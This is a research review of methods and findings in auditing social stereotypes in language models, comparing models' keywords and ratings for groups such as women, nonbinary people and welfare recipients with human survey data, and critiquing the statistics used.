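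Asking a model to answer from a particular position can also change its output. In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026), most models gave very different social-class ratings to Straattaal, a style of Dutch common among young people in multi-ethnic cities, and another language variety. The average difference was more than 40 units. Telling models to answer as a member of the group that uses Straattaal reduced the difference by about 12 units, while telling them to answer as an outsider had no significant effect.

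*What Are Chatbots' Stereotypes About?* (Nicolas and Caliskan, 2025) provides more direct evidence on keywords. It updates the taxonomy study and adds ChatGPT 4.5. Nicolas and Caliskan describe their prompts as reliable and valid. They found largely the same dimensions whether they asked for cultural or personal stereotypes, but how often some dimensions appeared depended on the prompt and the model. The range of dimensions therefore seems more robust than the exact share of each.

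### Language and visible reasoning

Most of these audits used English, and evidence from other tasks suggests that their results may not hold in other languages. Giskard's *StereoTales* analysed more than 650,000 stories that 23 models wrote in 10 languages. It found over 1,500 statistically significant associations, some of which all the models shared, but the harmful ones were usually specific to a language or a cultural region. *ChatGPT changes its personality and adopts cultural stereotypes*, from the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya, reports that ChatGPT's answers to a personality test changed with the language of the chat. They also changed between English-speaking countries, so even an English-only audit needs to specify which society the question is about.

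When researchers translate a keyword request into another language, they must also either translate the answers into English or build new dictionaries, because the stereotype dictionaries are in English. If the scores then differ between languages, the cause could be the model or the translation.

Many newer chat models generate a passage of reasoning before their answer, which could affect keywords more than StereoMap's request for reasons did. Jeoung and colleagues modelled their prompt on step-by-step reasoning but asked for the keywords first, so the reasons could not have influenced the keywords. When the reasoning comes first, every keyword depends on it. The keywords could be milder if the reasoning discusses avoiding offence, or harsher if it lists common stereotypes.

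Reasoning also makes the order of the words harder to interpret. A model may draft a list in its reasoning and rearrange it in the answer, so the first keyword in the answer may not be the first one it generated. Researchers can test for both effects by sending the model the same request with reasoning switched on and off, if the developer allows this.

The reasons a model gives afterwards for its keywords are weak evidence of how it arrived at them. Three people judged whether the reasons in StereoMap fitted the keywords, and average scores were between 0.90 and 0.95 out of 1. These scores show that the reasons were consistent with the keywords, but a model could achieve that by making up a plausible reason for any keyword.

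### What others need to repeat an audit

Developers update and withdraw chatbots, often without giving researchers access to old versions. Google has since replaced Bard, for example, so nobody can rerun that part of StereoMap. Nicolas and Caliskan give the dates of the ChatGPT versions they used and have put their terms and data online, which at least allows others to check and rescore the results. To make an audit repeatable, or to let others check it once the model is gone, researchers should report:

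- the exact model version, the date, and whether they used the public chatbot or a programming interface, since a public chatbot may have a hidden system prompt
- the full system prompt and request, including any translated or reworded versions
- every label, and the number of usable lists for each one
- the temperature, the number of runs and whether reasoning was switched on
- the refusal rate for each group, with partial refusals counted separately
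- the number of words before and after cleaning, and the coverage for each group
- the results for the first few words as well as the whole list, especially in comparisons with people
- the results for at least one prompt with a different format, since a mere change of phrasing may be too weak a test

Researchers should also publish the raw output with the words in their original order, so that others can shorten the lists to match a human survey or apply a different dictionary without prompting the model again.

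## What audits across 87 groups found

Nicolas and Caliskan used their 50-word prompt in two audits of 87 groups. The first, published in *PNAS Nexus* in November 2024, tested whether representativeness and direction are separate properties of a model's stereotypes. The second, the taxonomy study, examined the topics of those stereotypes. Its 2024 preprint covers ChatGPT 3.5, Mixtral 8x7B and the base version of Llama 3, and the version published in October 2025 adds ChatGPT 4.5. The preprint's figures for coverage, topics, direction and valence therefore describe only the three older models.

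### The topics of the models' keywords

In the preprint, the stereotype dictionaries covered 93.5% of ChatGPT's keywords, 94.3% of Llama 3's and 88.4% of Mixtral's. In the 2022 studies, they covered about 85% of people's keywords. Coverage may be higher for models because they make few typing errors and don't give nonsense answers, and because the dictionaries had grown from 14,449 words to more than 15,700.

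Warmth and Competence accounted for about 54% of the keywords from ChatGPT and Mixtral and 63% of those from Llama 3. An audit limited to these two dimensions would miss about 40% of ChatGPT's keywords, even though the dictionaries can assign them to a topic.

Nicolas and Caliskan compared the models with 797 people who had each listed three words for several of the same groups:

| Share of all keywords | People | ChatGPT 3.5 | Mixtral | Llama 3 (base) |
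|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 17.7% | 20.9% | 17.7% | 16.8% |
| Morality | 15.8% | 17.0% | 17.3% | 24.7% |
| Sociability | 15.7% | 12.5% | 12.3% | 17.6% |
| Assertiveness | 14.2% | 19.9% | 16.6% | 20.6% |
| Status | 9.4% | 9.4% | 9.3% | 6.0% |
| Appearance | 8.0% | 6.6% | 7.6% | 6.2% |
| Emotion | 7.6% | 5.0% | 5.5% | 7.1% |
| Beliefs | 6.9% | 10.2% | 8.0% | 6.6% |
| Deviance | 3.8% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
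| Health | 3.3% | 3.6% | 3.8% | 4.5% |
| Occupation | 2.3% | 3.5% | 5.1% | 1.5% |
| Other | 2.2% | 3.4% | 4.3% | 2.8% |
| Social groups | 2.1% | 2.2% | 2.4% | 2.2% |
| Geography | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 1.2% |

The first four rows add up to about 70% for ChatGPT, not 54%, because some words count towards more than one dimension.

The four parts of Warmth and Competence were the most common topics in every column, though in different orders. Assertiveness came last of the four in people's lists but second in ChatGPT's. List length may explain some of this difference, since Assertiveness words became more common towards the end of ChatGPT's lists of 50. ChatGPT produced about a third fewer words about emotions than people did, and about 50% more about politics and religion. Llama 3 stood out for Morality, which accounted for a quarter of its keywords.

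### What the correlations with people compare

The preprint summarises the similarity between models and people with three correlations for each model:

| Correlation with people | ChatGPT 3.5 | Mixtral | Llama 3 (base) | Dimensions compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of keywords | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 14 |
| Direction | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 8 |
| Valence | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 14 |

Each correlation compares averages over all groups. For the first row, Nicolas and Caliskan averaged the share of words in each of 14 dimensions, such as Ability, over the groups, then correlated the model's 14 averages with people's. A correlation of 0.94 means that topics common in people's lists overall are also common in the model's, but the lists for any particular group, such as nurses or Muslims, could still differ.

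Suppose people's words for nurses are 60% about Warmth, 30% about Competence and 10% about Health, while their words for doctors are 20%, 70% and 10%. The averages over the two groups are 40%, 50% and 10%. A model that swaps the percentages for nurses and doctors has the same averages, so its averages have a correlation of 1 with people's, even though it is wrong about both groups.

The correlations for shares are also high mainly because four dimensions are much more common than the other ten. A model can put those four in the wrong order and still score well. Llama 3's correlation was 0.94, even though Ability came first of the four in people's lists and last in the model's. Using the same dictionaries for people and models may also raise the correlations, since a long word list such as the one for Morality will match many words from any source. But dictionary size can't be the whole explanation,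 because the Health dictionary is also long and Health words were rare in every column.

The correlations for direction rest on only eight dimensions, and with so few, a correlation must reach about 0.71 to be statistically significant. None of the three does. The averages behind them are more informative:

| Average direction (−1 to 1) | People | ChatGPT 3.5 | Mixtral | Llama 3 (base) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
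| Assertiveness | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Ability | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| Status | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Beliefs | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Sociability | −0.02 | 0.28 | 0.45 | −0.14 |
| Morality | −0.09 | 0.30 | 0.45 | −0.14 |
| Deviance | −0.52 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Health | −0.75 | −0.40 | −0.50 | −0.56 |

Deviance accounts for most of the disagreement. People's words on this dimension were mostly at the low end, which includes "normal" and "average", while the models' were mostly at the high end, which includes "unique" and "weird". Without Deviance, ChatGPT's correlation rises from 0.56 to about 0.92. If Health is also left out, it falls to about 0.68. The correlation changes so much when one dimension is removed that it is a poor summary of how closely a model matches people.

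The correlations for valence were low because the chat models differed from people in which dimensions had the most positive words. Assertiveness ranked second in people's lists but seventh in ChatGPT's and Mixtral's, while Emotion ranked ninth in people's lists and fourth in both models'. The chat models' words were also more positive overall, but this alone would not explain the low correlations, because adding the same amount to every dimension's valence would leave the correlation unchanged.

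### Agreement about particular groups

The *PNAS Nexus* study is a better test of whether a model and people describe the same groups in similar ways. Nicolas and Caliskan analysed ChatGPT 3.5 and SBERT, using SBERT to find the 50 words closest in meaning to each group term, such as "millionaires". They also asked 1,790 Americans for keywords and paired their scores with the models' scores for the same terms, which gave 506 matched observations.

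| Correlation between model and people | ChatGPT 3.5 | SBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth, direction | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Competence, direction | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Warmth, share of keywords | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Competence, share of keywords | 0.50 | 0.22 |

A correlation of 0.50 means that ChatGPT's scores account for about 25% of the variation in people's scores. Terms that people described as competent tended to get more competent words from ChatGPT, but with many exceptions. The agreement is much weaker than the 0.94 in the taxonomy study suggests, and the 0.50 is more relevant for a researcher who wants to use a model's keywords in place of a survey about particular groups.

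Random error in the human data makes the agreement look weaker than it is. About 11 people described each term, giving four words each. If the scores from such small samples had a reliability of 0.6, for example, even a model that matched the true averages perfectly would correlate with the scores at only √0.6, or about 0.77. ChatGPT's 0.50 would then correspond to a true correlation of about 0.65. However, the 506 observations include many near-synonyms for the same groups, so they provide less evidence than 506 independent observations would.

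Nicolas and Caliskan tested discriminant validity with words about the body, such as "eyes" and "legs", and hesitations such as "uh". None of ChatGPT's scores for Warmth or Competence correlated significantly with either. The hesitation test is easy to pass, because people rarely type "uh" when asked for a characteristic, so the hesitation score is nearly always zero and cannot correlate strongly with anything.

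A harder test is whether the scores distinguish Competence from Warmth. The direction of ChatGPT's Competence words correlated at 0.50 with the direction of people's Competence words, but at only 0.19 with the direction of their Warmth words, so the scores measure more than whether people like a group. SBERT did worse. The direction of its Warmth words correlated at only 0.12 with the direction of people's Warmth words. The share of its words that were about Warmth had a stronger but negative correlation (−0.28), so people tended to see a group as colder when more of SBERT's words for it were about Warmth.

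Overall evaluations of groups agreed more closely. In the taxonomy preprint, the valence of ChatGPT's keywords explained 55% of the variation in how positively people thought society views each group (a correlation of about 0.74). The figures for Mixtral and Llama 3 were 29% and 28%, but they may not be comparable with ChatGPT's. The AIC, a measure of fit that depends partly on the number of observations, was about ten times as high for these two models. This suggests that the researchers counted each group as one observation for ChatGPT, but each term as one for the others. Averaging over a group's terms removes some noise, so it could account for part of ChatGPT's lead.

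### What an audit of direction alone misses

Most earlier audits measured whether a model's words about a group were favourable, either in general or on a particular dimension. In the *PNAS Nexus* study, Nicolas and Caliskan tested whether this also reveals how much of a description concerns that dimension. They predicted the share of Warmth words from the direction of those words and its square, which captures how extreme the words are either way. Together, these explained only 5% of the variation in ChatGPT's share of Warmth words and 6% for Competence. For SBERT, both figures were below 4%.

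Some pairs of groups make the difference easier to see. The gaps in this table are values of Cohen's *d*, which expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations:

| Pair of groups in ChatGPT | Dimension | Gap in direction | Gap in share | Larger share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers and musicians | Competence | 0.07 | 1.36 | Engineers |
| Christians and Hindus | Warmth | 0.08 | 3.38 | Christians |
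| White-collar and blue-collar workers | Competence | 0.65 | 3.57 | White-collar workers |
| Welfare recipients and unemployed people | Warmth | 0.96 | 3.55 | Welfare recipients |
| Women and men | Warmth | 1.00 | 1.40 | Women |

ChatGPT's words about competence were equally favourable for engineers and musicians, but they made up more of the description of engineers. An audit that measured only direction, or how favourable the words were, would find no difference between the two groups. Similarly, welfare recipients and unemployed people both got fairly cold words, but coldness was a much larger part of the description of welfare recipients.

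The best-known pair, women and men, is weaker evidence. Their gap in the direction of Warmth was one standard deviation, which is large and not much smaller than the gap of 1.40 in the share of Warmth words. Nicolas and Caliskan describe the direction as similar for the two groups because the gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.056), but an audit of direction with a few more terms might have detected a difference too. They advise caution when comparing a significant result with a non-significant one. In the taxonomy study, ChatGPT's keywords focused more on Sociability for women and more on Assertiveness for men.

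Nicolas and Caliskan also replaced the names of groups with surnames that are common among Asian, Hispanic and White Americans. ChatGPT's averages were as follows:

| Surnames | Warmth, direction | Warmth, share | Competence, direction | Competence, share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.64 | 21% | 0.78 | 34% |
| Hispanic | 0.83 | 36% | 0.93 | 31% |
| White | 0.95 | 41% | 0.88 | 43% |

Competence made up 31% of ChatGPT's keywords for Hispanic surnames and 43% for White ones, a gap of about six words in a list of 50. An audit of direction alone would have missed this gap, because Hispanic surnames scored slightly higher than White ones on the direction of Competence, and that difference was not significant. Nicolas and Caliskan suggest that other topics, such as foreign origin, may have replaced the missing competence words. Direction alone would have revealed a difference in Warmth for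 Asian surnames, which scored significantly lower than the other two groups.

Direction and share were more closely related for surnames than for group names. In ChatGPT's lists, direction explained 37% of the variation in the share of Warmth words and 27% of the variation in the share of Competence words. SBERT again classified a smaller share of words as Competence for Hispanic surnames (2.7%) than for White ones (6.6%). These shares amount to about one and three words in 50, so the direction scores for these surnames are based on almost no data.

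The distinction matters for attempts to remove bias. Some methods train a model on "anti-stereotypes", which reverse the direction of common associations. A model that described women as cold might then describe them as warm, but Warmth could still make up the same share of the description. Nicolas and Caliskan recommend also testing how such methods affect shares.

Shares also helped to predict ChatGPT's ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, of how positively American society views each group. The direction of the Warmth and Competence keywords explained 14% of the variation in these ratings. Adding the shares raised this to 20%, and adding interactions between direction and share raised it to 32%. The direction of the Competence words predicted the rating much more strongly when a list contained many of them, and did not significantly predict it when a list contained few.

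Nicolas and Caliskan compare this interaction with the one in the human studies, but the audit's interaction may have a simpler cause. Direction in the human studies came from a rating scale, so its accuracy did not depend on the number of keywords, whereas the audit calculated direction from the keywords. If a list has only two words about competence, their average direction is a noisy measure and will predict everything less well. The interaction could therefore appear even if ChatGPT gave no more weight to common topics than to rare ones.

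The taxonomy preprint extends the prediction to all dimensions. The overall valence of ChatGPT's keywords explained 24% of the variation in its ratings, while separate scores for each dimension together explained 53%. The figures rose from 28% to 43% for Mixtral and from 29% to 34% for Llama 3. The gain for ChatGPT is too large to come just from adding predictors, since there were only a few dozen for more than a thousand terms. The smaller gain for Llama 3 is hard to interpret because its keywords and ratings came from different versions of the model.

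### Why the chat models' words were more positive

On the valence scale from −1 to 1, the average keyword scored 0.19 for ChatGPT and 0.26 for Mixtral. Llama 3's average was −0.03, which was not significantly different from zero. Both chat models had positive averages on all 14 dimensions. Morality was among the dimensions where they differed most from people, whose words averaged −0.02, compared with 0.27 for ChatGPT and 0.42 for Mixtral.

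In Nicolas and Caliskan's data, human stereotypes appear close to neutral, although the researchers write that such stereotypes tend to be negative. People's averages were above zero on seven dimensions and below zero on seven, ranging from −0.31 for Health to 0.14 for Ability. The chat models' words are unusually positive compared with this roughly balanced human baseline.

The most likely cause is chat training. Developers have people compare or rate possible answers, then train the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. Raters who dislike insults will steer a model away from "lazy" and towards "resilient", even if its training text contains both. Developers may also add safeguards against harmful statements about groups. For this reason, Nicolas and Caliskan expected chat models to be at least as positive as people and the base model to be more negative.

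The design of the comparison may also have contributed, because a common insult counts only once in a model's list and the other words may be milder. Refusals may also have removed the terms for which ChatGPT's keywords would have been most negative.

The base version of Llama 3 was much closer to people's average valence than the chat models were, which fits the chat-training explanation. But other differences between the models, such as their training text and prompts, could also explain the gap, and a single base model cannot show how much base models vary. Even the two chat models differed by 0.08. Comparing the base and chat versions of Llama 3 with the same sentence-completion prompt would isolate the effect of chat training much better. Testing several such pairs from different developers would show whether the effect is general.

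Llama 3 also resembled people less than its average suggests. Its correlation with people for valence was 0.11, the lowest of the three models. Sociability words were the most negative in its lists but slightly positive in people's. A base model's keywords are therefore not simply a record of what people would write without social pressure.

A model can describe groups in positive words on average and still treat them unequally. Nicolas and Caliskan found that ChatGPT's keywords were more negative for poor people than for rich people on most dimensions. If chat training makes the words for every group more positive by the same amount, the gaps between groups remain. Positive words can also hide other associations. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can pass direct tests for social bias and still show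 biases in less direct ones. In keyword listing, the model is asked about a group openly, so the method is closer to the direct tests that chat models have learned to pass.

### Reliability, newer models and other languages

In the 2025 version of the taxonomy study, Nicolas and Caliskan consider the prompts reliable and valid, partly because the keywords predicted the content of stories the models wrote about the same groups. They found the same 14 dimensions as in people's stereotypes, with heavy overlap between models. The 14 now include Family, which the preprint had counted under "Other".

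The agreement on dimensions is encouraging, but it is not a demanding test, because fourteen broad topics that cover about 90% of the words used for social groups will probably reappear in any model that writes fluent English. Producing the same list twice at a temperature of 0 is also an easy test of reliability. Stable results across wordings are stronger evidence, but even those would not show that the keywords match what people think.

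Newer models have replaced all four chatbots and language models in the taxonomy study. The findings about topics may well apply to the newer models, since they were similar in models from three developers and in people. The findings about valence are less likely to apply because they depend on how developers train their models to talk about groups, which can change with every release. Shares for a particular group, such as the 31% for Hispanic surnames, describe one version of ChatGPT in 2024.

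Some more recent audits cover newer models or more languages but use other formats. Giskard (2026) examined which attributes models combined in the same character, such as a low income and a basic education, in StereoTales, the collection of stories from 23 models in 10 languages. It kept a pair only if it occurred at least twice as often as it would by chance, and classified 118 of the 1,580 significant associations, or about 7%, as harmful. Such an audit can detect a link between two attributes that a model would never mention if asked to describe a group. But its results cannot be compared with the shares in the taxonomy study, because it counts pairs of attributes in stories rather than words in lists.

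Like keyword listing, the method in Pan, Raj and Zhu's *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations* aims to find associations the researcher did not specify in advance, but it extracts them from longer texts. *Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes* (2025) uses debates to evaluate models in several languages, on the grounds that subtle biases are likely to appear in the kinds of open-ended text people actually request.

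*Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes* also describes work by Naous and colleagues (2024), who found a strong Western bias in Arabic language models and linked it to the uneven content of training sources such as Wikipedia. A model asked in Arabic for keywords about a group might therefore reproduce Western stereotypes. To detect this, researchers would need keywords from Arabic speakers about the same groups. If they used the American data for comparison, the model could look accurate because it was repeating Western stereotypes.

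## Keywords about sexual and gender minorities from people and models

Nicolas and Caliskan's audits covered 87 groups. *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (Ostrow and Lopez, 2025) covers only seven: women, men, nonbinary people (who do not identify as simply male or female), gay men, lesbians, bisexual people and heterosexual people. Both people and language models rated each group, selected a term that describes it, and listed keywords, so we can compare keywords with ratings, and people with models, for the same groups. The paper presents most results as charts, and Ostrow's master's thesis, *Shrill Girls and Soy Boys* (2024), gives the exact averages behind some of them.

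### A new survey of people

The earlier surveys based on the stereotype content model had asked about women, men and gay men, but not about nonbinary people, lesbians, bisexual people or heterosexual people. StereoMap had asked language models about all of these groups except nonbinary people, so researchers had models' answers about lesbians, for example, but no human answers to compare them with. In summer 2024, Ostrow and Lopez surveyed 97 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants.

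Each respondent answered three questions about every group:

- **Rating:** how well terms such as "warm" and "competent" describe the group in society's eyes, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely).
- **Selection:** which of 20 terms describes the group best. Ten were positive and the other ten were their opposites, such as "cold" for "warm".
- **Keywords:** which other words represent society's view of the group.

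Respondents listed keywords last, after they had seen lists of words about Warmth and Competence. According to Ostrow, the selection task included "unkind" as an option, which means that its opposite, "kind", was there too. "Kind" was one of the five most frequent keywords for gay men and for bisexual people. The survey may therefore overstate how often Warmth and Competence come to mind unprompted.

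Most respondents (79%) were 35 or younger, and only 2% (about two people) were nonbinary. The survey did not record sexual orientation or country, so it is unclear how many respondents were gay, lesbian or bisexual, or which society they had in mind. Ostrow and Lopez also warn that heavy news coverage of these groups in 2024 may have affected what respondents thought society believed.

### The same questions for three models

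Ostrow and Lopez tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash and the smallest chat version of Llama 2. They adapted their prompts from StereoMap, including its request for five keywords and the reasons for them. They sent each model the keyword prompt ten times per group, which gives up to 50 keywords per group. They set the temperature to 0.9 for GPT and Gemini and 0.6 for Llama, which wrote irrelevant text at higher settings.

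Models rated each group on 22 terms, while people rated a shorter list to avoid fatigue. The results hardly changed when Ostrow and Lopez repeated the analysis with only the terms that other researchers had found most valid. A more serious difference is that models selected only from positive terms, because they generally refused to use negative ones.

Gemini's default safety settings blocked about a third of the prompts, so the researchers switched them off after checking that this made little difference to the answers. GPT answered every survey prompt, but Gemini and Llama still refused many. Ostrow found that refusals depended more on the type of prompt than on the group. Both models refused most often for heterosexual people and least often for men, with bisexual people second lowest.

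### Ratings

The table gives each group's average rating for Warmth, followed by its average for Competence.

| | People | GPT-3.5 | Gemini 1.5 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 3.55 / 2.62 | 4.01 / 3.23 | 3.86 / 2.85 | 3.65 / 3.26 |
| Men | 2.13 / 3.95 | 2.94 / 3.90 | 2.82 / 3.92 | 2.89 / 3.55 |
| Heterosexual people | 3.24 / 3.72 | 3.31 / 3.76 | 2.96 / 3.50 | 3.23 / 3.55 |
| Gay men | 3.10 / 2.98 | 3.42 / 3.10 | 3.30 / 3.05 | 3.59 / 3.14 |
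| Lesbians | 2.64 / 3.13 | 3.46 / 3.19 | 3.21 / 3.16 | 3.25 / 3.19 |
| Bisexual people | 2.88 / 2.82 | 3.27 / 2.98 | 3.51 / 2.96 | 3.18 / 3.04 |
| Nonbinary people | 2.60 / 2.27 | 3.04 / 2.84 | 3.51 / 2.92 | 3.18 / 3.05 |

Survey respondents gave nonbinary people the lowest combined ratings and heterosexual people the highest. Ostrow and Lopez conclude that all four minorities scored consistently lower on Competence, and that bisexual and nonbinary people also scored lower on Warmth than most other groups. The averages support this only in part. The minorities scored lower on Competence than men and heterosexual people, but in the human survey women scored lower than gay men, lesbians and bisexual people. On Warmth, bisexual people came fourth of seven in the survey, and Gemini put bisexual and nonbinary people joint second.

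Small differences in the human column may also be due to chance. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1, each average from 97 people would be uncertain by about 0.2 in either direction. The 0.04 gap in Warmth between lesbians and nonbinary people is within that range, while the low Competence score of nonbinary people is well outside it.

The models' averages for Competence follow people's closely. Across the seven groups, the correlation is 0.93 for GPT and Gemini and 0.88 for Llama. For Warmth it is 0.83 for GPT, 0.85 for Llama and 0.58 for Gemini, but these figures depend heavily on women and men, the warmest and coldest groups in the human survey. Without those two groups, the correlations for Warmth fall to 0.35 for GPT, 0.44 for Llama and −0.62 for Gemini, while those for Competence stay at about 0.9. Five groups are too few for a precise estimate, but there is only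 weak evidence that models reproduce society's view of how warm sexual and gender minorities are.

The models also rated most groups more favourably than people did. The gap was especially large for nonbinary people, whose Competence the models rated 0.57 to 0.78 points higher.

### Selected terms

The results of the selection task mostly matched the ratings. Respondents chose Warmth terms most often for women and Competence terms most often for men. They chose the largest share of negative terms for nonbinary people, followed by bisexual people, and the smallest for heterosexual people. Gay men were an exception, since respondents rated them slightly higher on Warmth but selected slightly more Competence terms for them.

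Llama refused this task so often that Ostrow and Lopez left it out of the results. GPT's choices were somewhat similar to people's. Gemini tended to choose terms from only one dimension for each group. Its ratings were similar, in that the groups it rated warmer were nearly always the ones it rated less competent. Neither model could choose negative terms, so the task cannot show whether they would have picked more of these for nonbinary people, as respondents did.

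### What the keywords added

The paper lists the five most frequent keywords for each group:

| | People | GPT-3.5 | Gemini 1.5 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | emotional, caring, weak, nurturing, insecure | compassionate, empathetic, nurturing, emotional, multitasking | nurturing, empathetic, emotional, communicative, intuitive | vulnerable, brave, creative, nurturing, emotional |
| Men | strong, leader, confident, aggressive, leaders | competent, assertive, traditional, conservative, confident | strong, rational, independent, competitive, provider | intelligent, confident, friendly, ambitious, hardworking |
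| Heterosexual people | normal, strong, natural, competitive, conservative | traditional, conservative, trustworthy, friendly, honest | traditional, normal, stable, family-oriented, romantic | normal, mainstream, stability, family-oriented, conservative |
| Gay men | flamboyant, weak, kind, loud, outgoing | creative, resilient, stylish, empathetic, diverse | fashionable, artistic, dramatic, flamboyant, partying | creative, vulnerable, resilient, flamboyant, emotional |
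| Lesbians | masculine, strong, manly, butch, loving | empathetic, resilient, strong, confident, diverse | independent, feminist, artistic, strong, masculine | strong, independent, creative, sexual, vibrant |
| Bisexual people | confused, kind, insecure, promiscuous, indecisive | fluid, diverse, inclusive, open-minded, misunderstood | open-minded, fluid, confused, experimental, attractive | confident, visibility, fluid, flirty, inclusive |
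| Nonbinary people | confused, weird, brave, lost, weak | inclusive, diverse, empathetic, courageous, progressive | fluid, creative, brave, open-minded, diverse | gender fluidity, androgyny, expressiveness, vibrant, creativity |

People's keywords broadly agree with their ratings but are much more specific. Respondents rated gay men and bisexual people only about 0.2 points apart on each dimension, but the two keyword lists share only the word "kind". Respondents described gay men as flamboyant and loud, and bisexual people as confused, indecisive and promiscuous. Ratings just below the middle of the scale did not reveal this stereotype. The list for nonbinary people contains both "brave" and "weak", a contrast that an average rating would hide.

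The keywords also suggest why respondents saw lesbians as more competent than warm, the reverse of how they saw women in general. Three of the five most common words for lesbians were "masculine", "manly" and "butch", so respondents may have partly applied the stereotype of men to them.

Many of the words concern neither Warmth nor Competence. Respondents called heterosexual people "normal" and "natural" and nonbinary people "weird", a contrast in Deviance in Nicolas and colleagues' scheme. "Conservative" and "progressive" concern Beliefs. Other words describe how masculine a group seems or how its members behave sexually. Ostrow and Lopez report no shares for these topics because they counted only Warmth and Competence words, although their dictionaries cover more dimensions. They also report no counts for individual words, so readers can't tell whether half of the respondents gave "confused"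 or only ten did. "Leader" and "leaders" take up two of the five places for men because the researchers did not merge the two forms.

### Whether people and models listed the same things

Ostrow and Lopez write that the models reflect people's answers "both quantitatively and qualitatively", and that GPT follows them most closely. The keywords support this less strongly than the ratings do. The human column lists 35 of people's most common words, and GPT's lists for the same groups contain only five of them, compared with seven for Llama and nine for Gemini.

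Most of GPT's matches were for women, men and heterosexual people. For the four minorities, it matched one word out of 20 ("strong", for lesbians). The comparison is crude because it treats "courageous" and "brave" as different words and ignores everything below fifth place. But the lists also differ in tone. People's words for nonbinary and bisexual people include "weird", "lost", "weak", "insecure" and "promiscuous", and none of these are among any model's most frequent words for the same group. The only clearly negative word that matched was Gemini's "confused".

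The models' words for minorities are mostly compliments, which fits the positive tone of the chat models in the larger audits. Some are so general that they hardly distinguish one minority from another. GPT, for example, used "diverse" for all four, though the word describes a group better than a person. Ostrow and Lopez point out that "courageous", "brave" and "resilient" count as Competence words but also allude to discrimination, since calling a group resilient implies that its members have had something to endure.

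A count of Warmth and Competence words would miss much of this. The researchers first looked up each keyword in the 2021 stereotype dictionaries and found 45% of the different keywords under Warmth or Competence. They then compared the embeddings of the remaining words with the average embeddings of their Warmth and Competence terms. They counted a word if its cosine similarity was above 0.55, the threshold that best reproduced the dictionaries' classifications.

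Ostrow adds that dictionary words counted only if they were on the positive side, so "weak" would not count as a Competence word even though it concerns Competence. But embeddings often place opposites close together, so a negative word missing from the dictionaries could still count. The percentages therefore mix representativeness with direction.

In the human survey, nonbinary and bisexual people had the smallest shares of Warmth and Competence words. The thesis suggests that a small share reflects low regard, but it could also mean that people associate these groups with other topics, or that they describe the groups' Competence in negative words. Scoring the same keywords separately for topic and direction would show which explanation is right.

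Ostrow also tried to bypass the models' answers by measuring the probability that Llama gave to each term in sentences such as "Lesbians are more competent than others". Warmth terms were more probable than Competence terms for every group, even men, whom Llama had rated as more competent than warm. Ostrow considers the test inconclusive. Warmth terms may have been more probable because some of them, such as "nice" and "kind", are very common words that a model will give a high probability in many sentences.

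### Stories and descriptions

Many people use chatbots for creative writing, but few ask them what society thinks of bisexuals, so Ostrow and Lopez gave the models five more prompts that did not mention stereotypes. In two, they asked for a story or a character description. In the other three, they asked the model to imagine a member of the group, or to imagine being one, and describe that person. The paper reports five runs per prompt and 50 texts per group, but five runs of five prompts would give 25 texts per group from each model, or 75 from all three.

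Software extracted the nouns, verbs and adjectives. The most frequent ones, such as "eyes", "hair" and "village", were similar for every group. To find more distinctive words, the researchers used the odds ratio, which compares how often a word occurs in texts about two groups. If "courage" makes up 20 of 1,000 words in texts about men and 5 of 1,000 in texts about women, the odds are 20 ÷ 980 and 5 ÷ 995, and the odds ratio is about 4.1. Ostrow compared the three gender groups with one another and the four sexual orientations with one another.

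Many of the results resembled those of the survey. Distinctive words for women included "compassion" and "kindness", and those for men included "courage" and "knowledge". But with so few texts, incidental details from a single story can make the list. GPT's most distinctive word for men was "dragon", and "mountains" was among its top five for both women and lesbians.

Ostrow and Lopez also found that the models often wrote about struggle when the character was nonbinary, bisexual or lesbian. Their example words, "challenges", "justice" and "messy", are not strong evidence. They treat "justice" as a sign of struggle in texts about lesbians, but cite a woman's passion for social justice as an example of Warmth. "Messy" can describe hair, as it does in one of Gemini's descriptions of a woman in the thesis. The paper's table lists "messy" under gay men, but the paper's text and the thesis both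 link it to bisexual people. Gemini's lists for the two groups therefore seem to be swapped in the table, and Llama's seem to be as well.

In the thesis, Llama's longer word lists include "discrimination" as a distinctive word for gay men, lesbians and bisexual people but not for heterosexual people, which makes the lists look more convincing at first. However, the list for gay men also contains "derogatory", "offensive" and "stereotypical", which are more typical of a chatbot's warning than of a story. Some of the analysed text therefore probably consisted of warnings.

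The passages themselves are better evidence. In one of GPT's stories, other villagers whisper about Alex, a nonbinary artist, and give Alex sideways glances. Llama, writing as a bisexual woman, described having faced "discrimination and marginalization", though the paper mistakenly attributes this passage to a lesbian character. In a story by Gemini, the village elders call a carpenter named Elara a deviant because she loves another woman. The prompt asked for a bisexual character, but the story only shows Elara being attracted to women.

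None of these passages endorses the prejudice. Elara leaves the village with her head held high, and the villagers come to celebrate Alex as an artist. Ostrow and Lopez object that such stories make painful experience seem the most typical part of these people's lives. In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), nonbinary and transgender participants also criticised ChatGPT's texts about nonbinary people as stereotypical and condescending, and women said the texts reduced nonbinary identity to struggles. The survey of 97 people had almost no nonbinary respondents who could have made this point.

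The printed passages are a small selection, and Ostrow notes that they do not represent every output. But in *Unequal Voices*, Ghosal, Gupta and Srikumar (2025) used three methods and also found that models write identifiably different text in queer and non-queer contexts.

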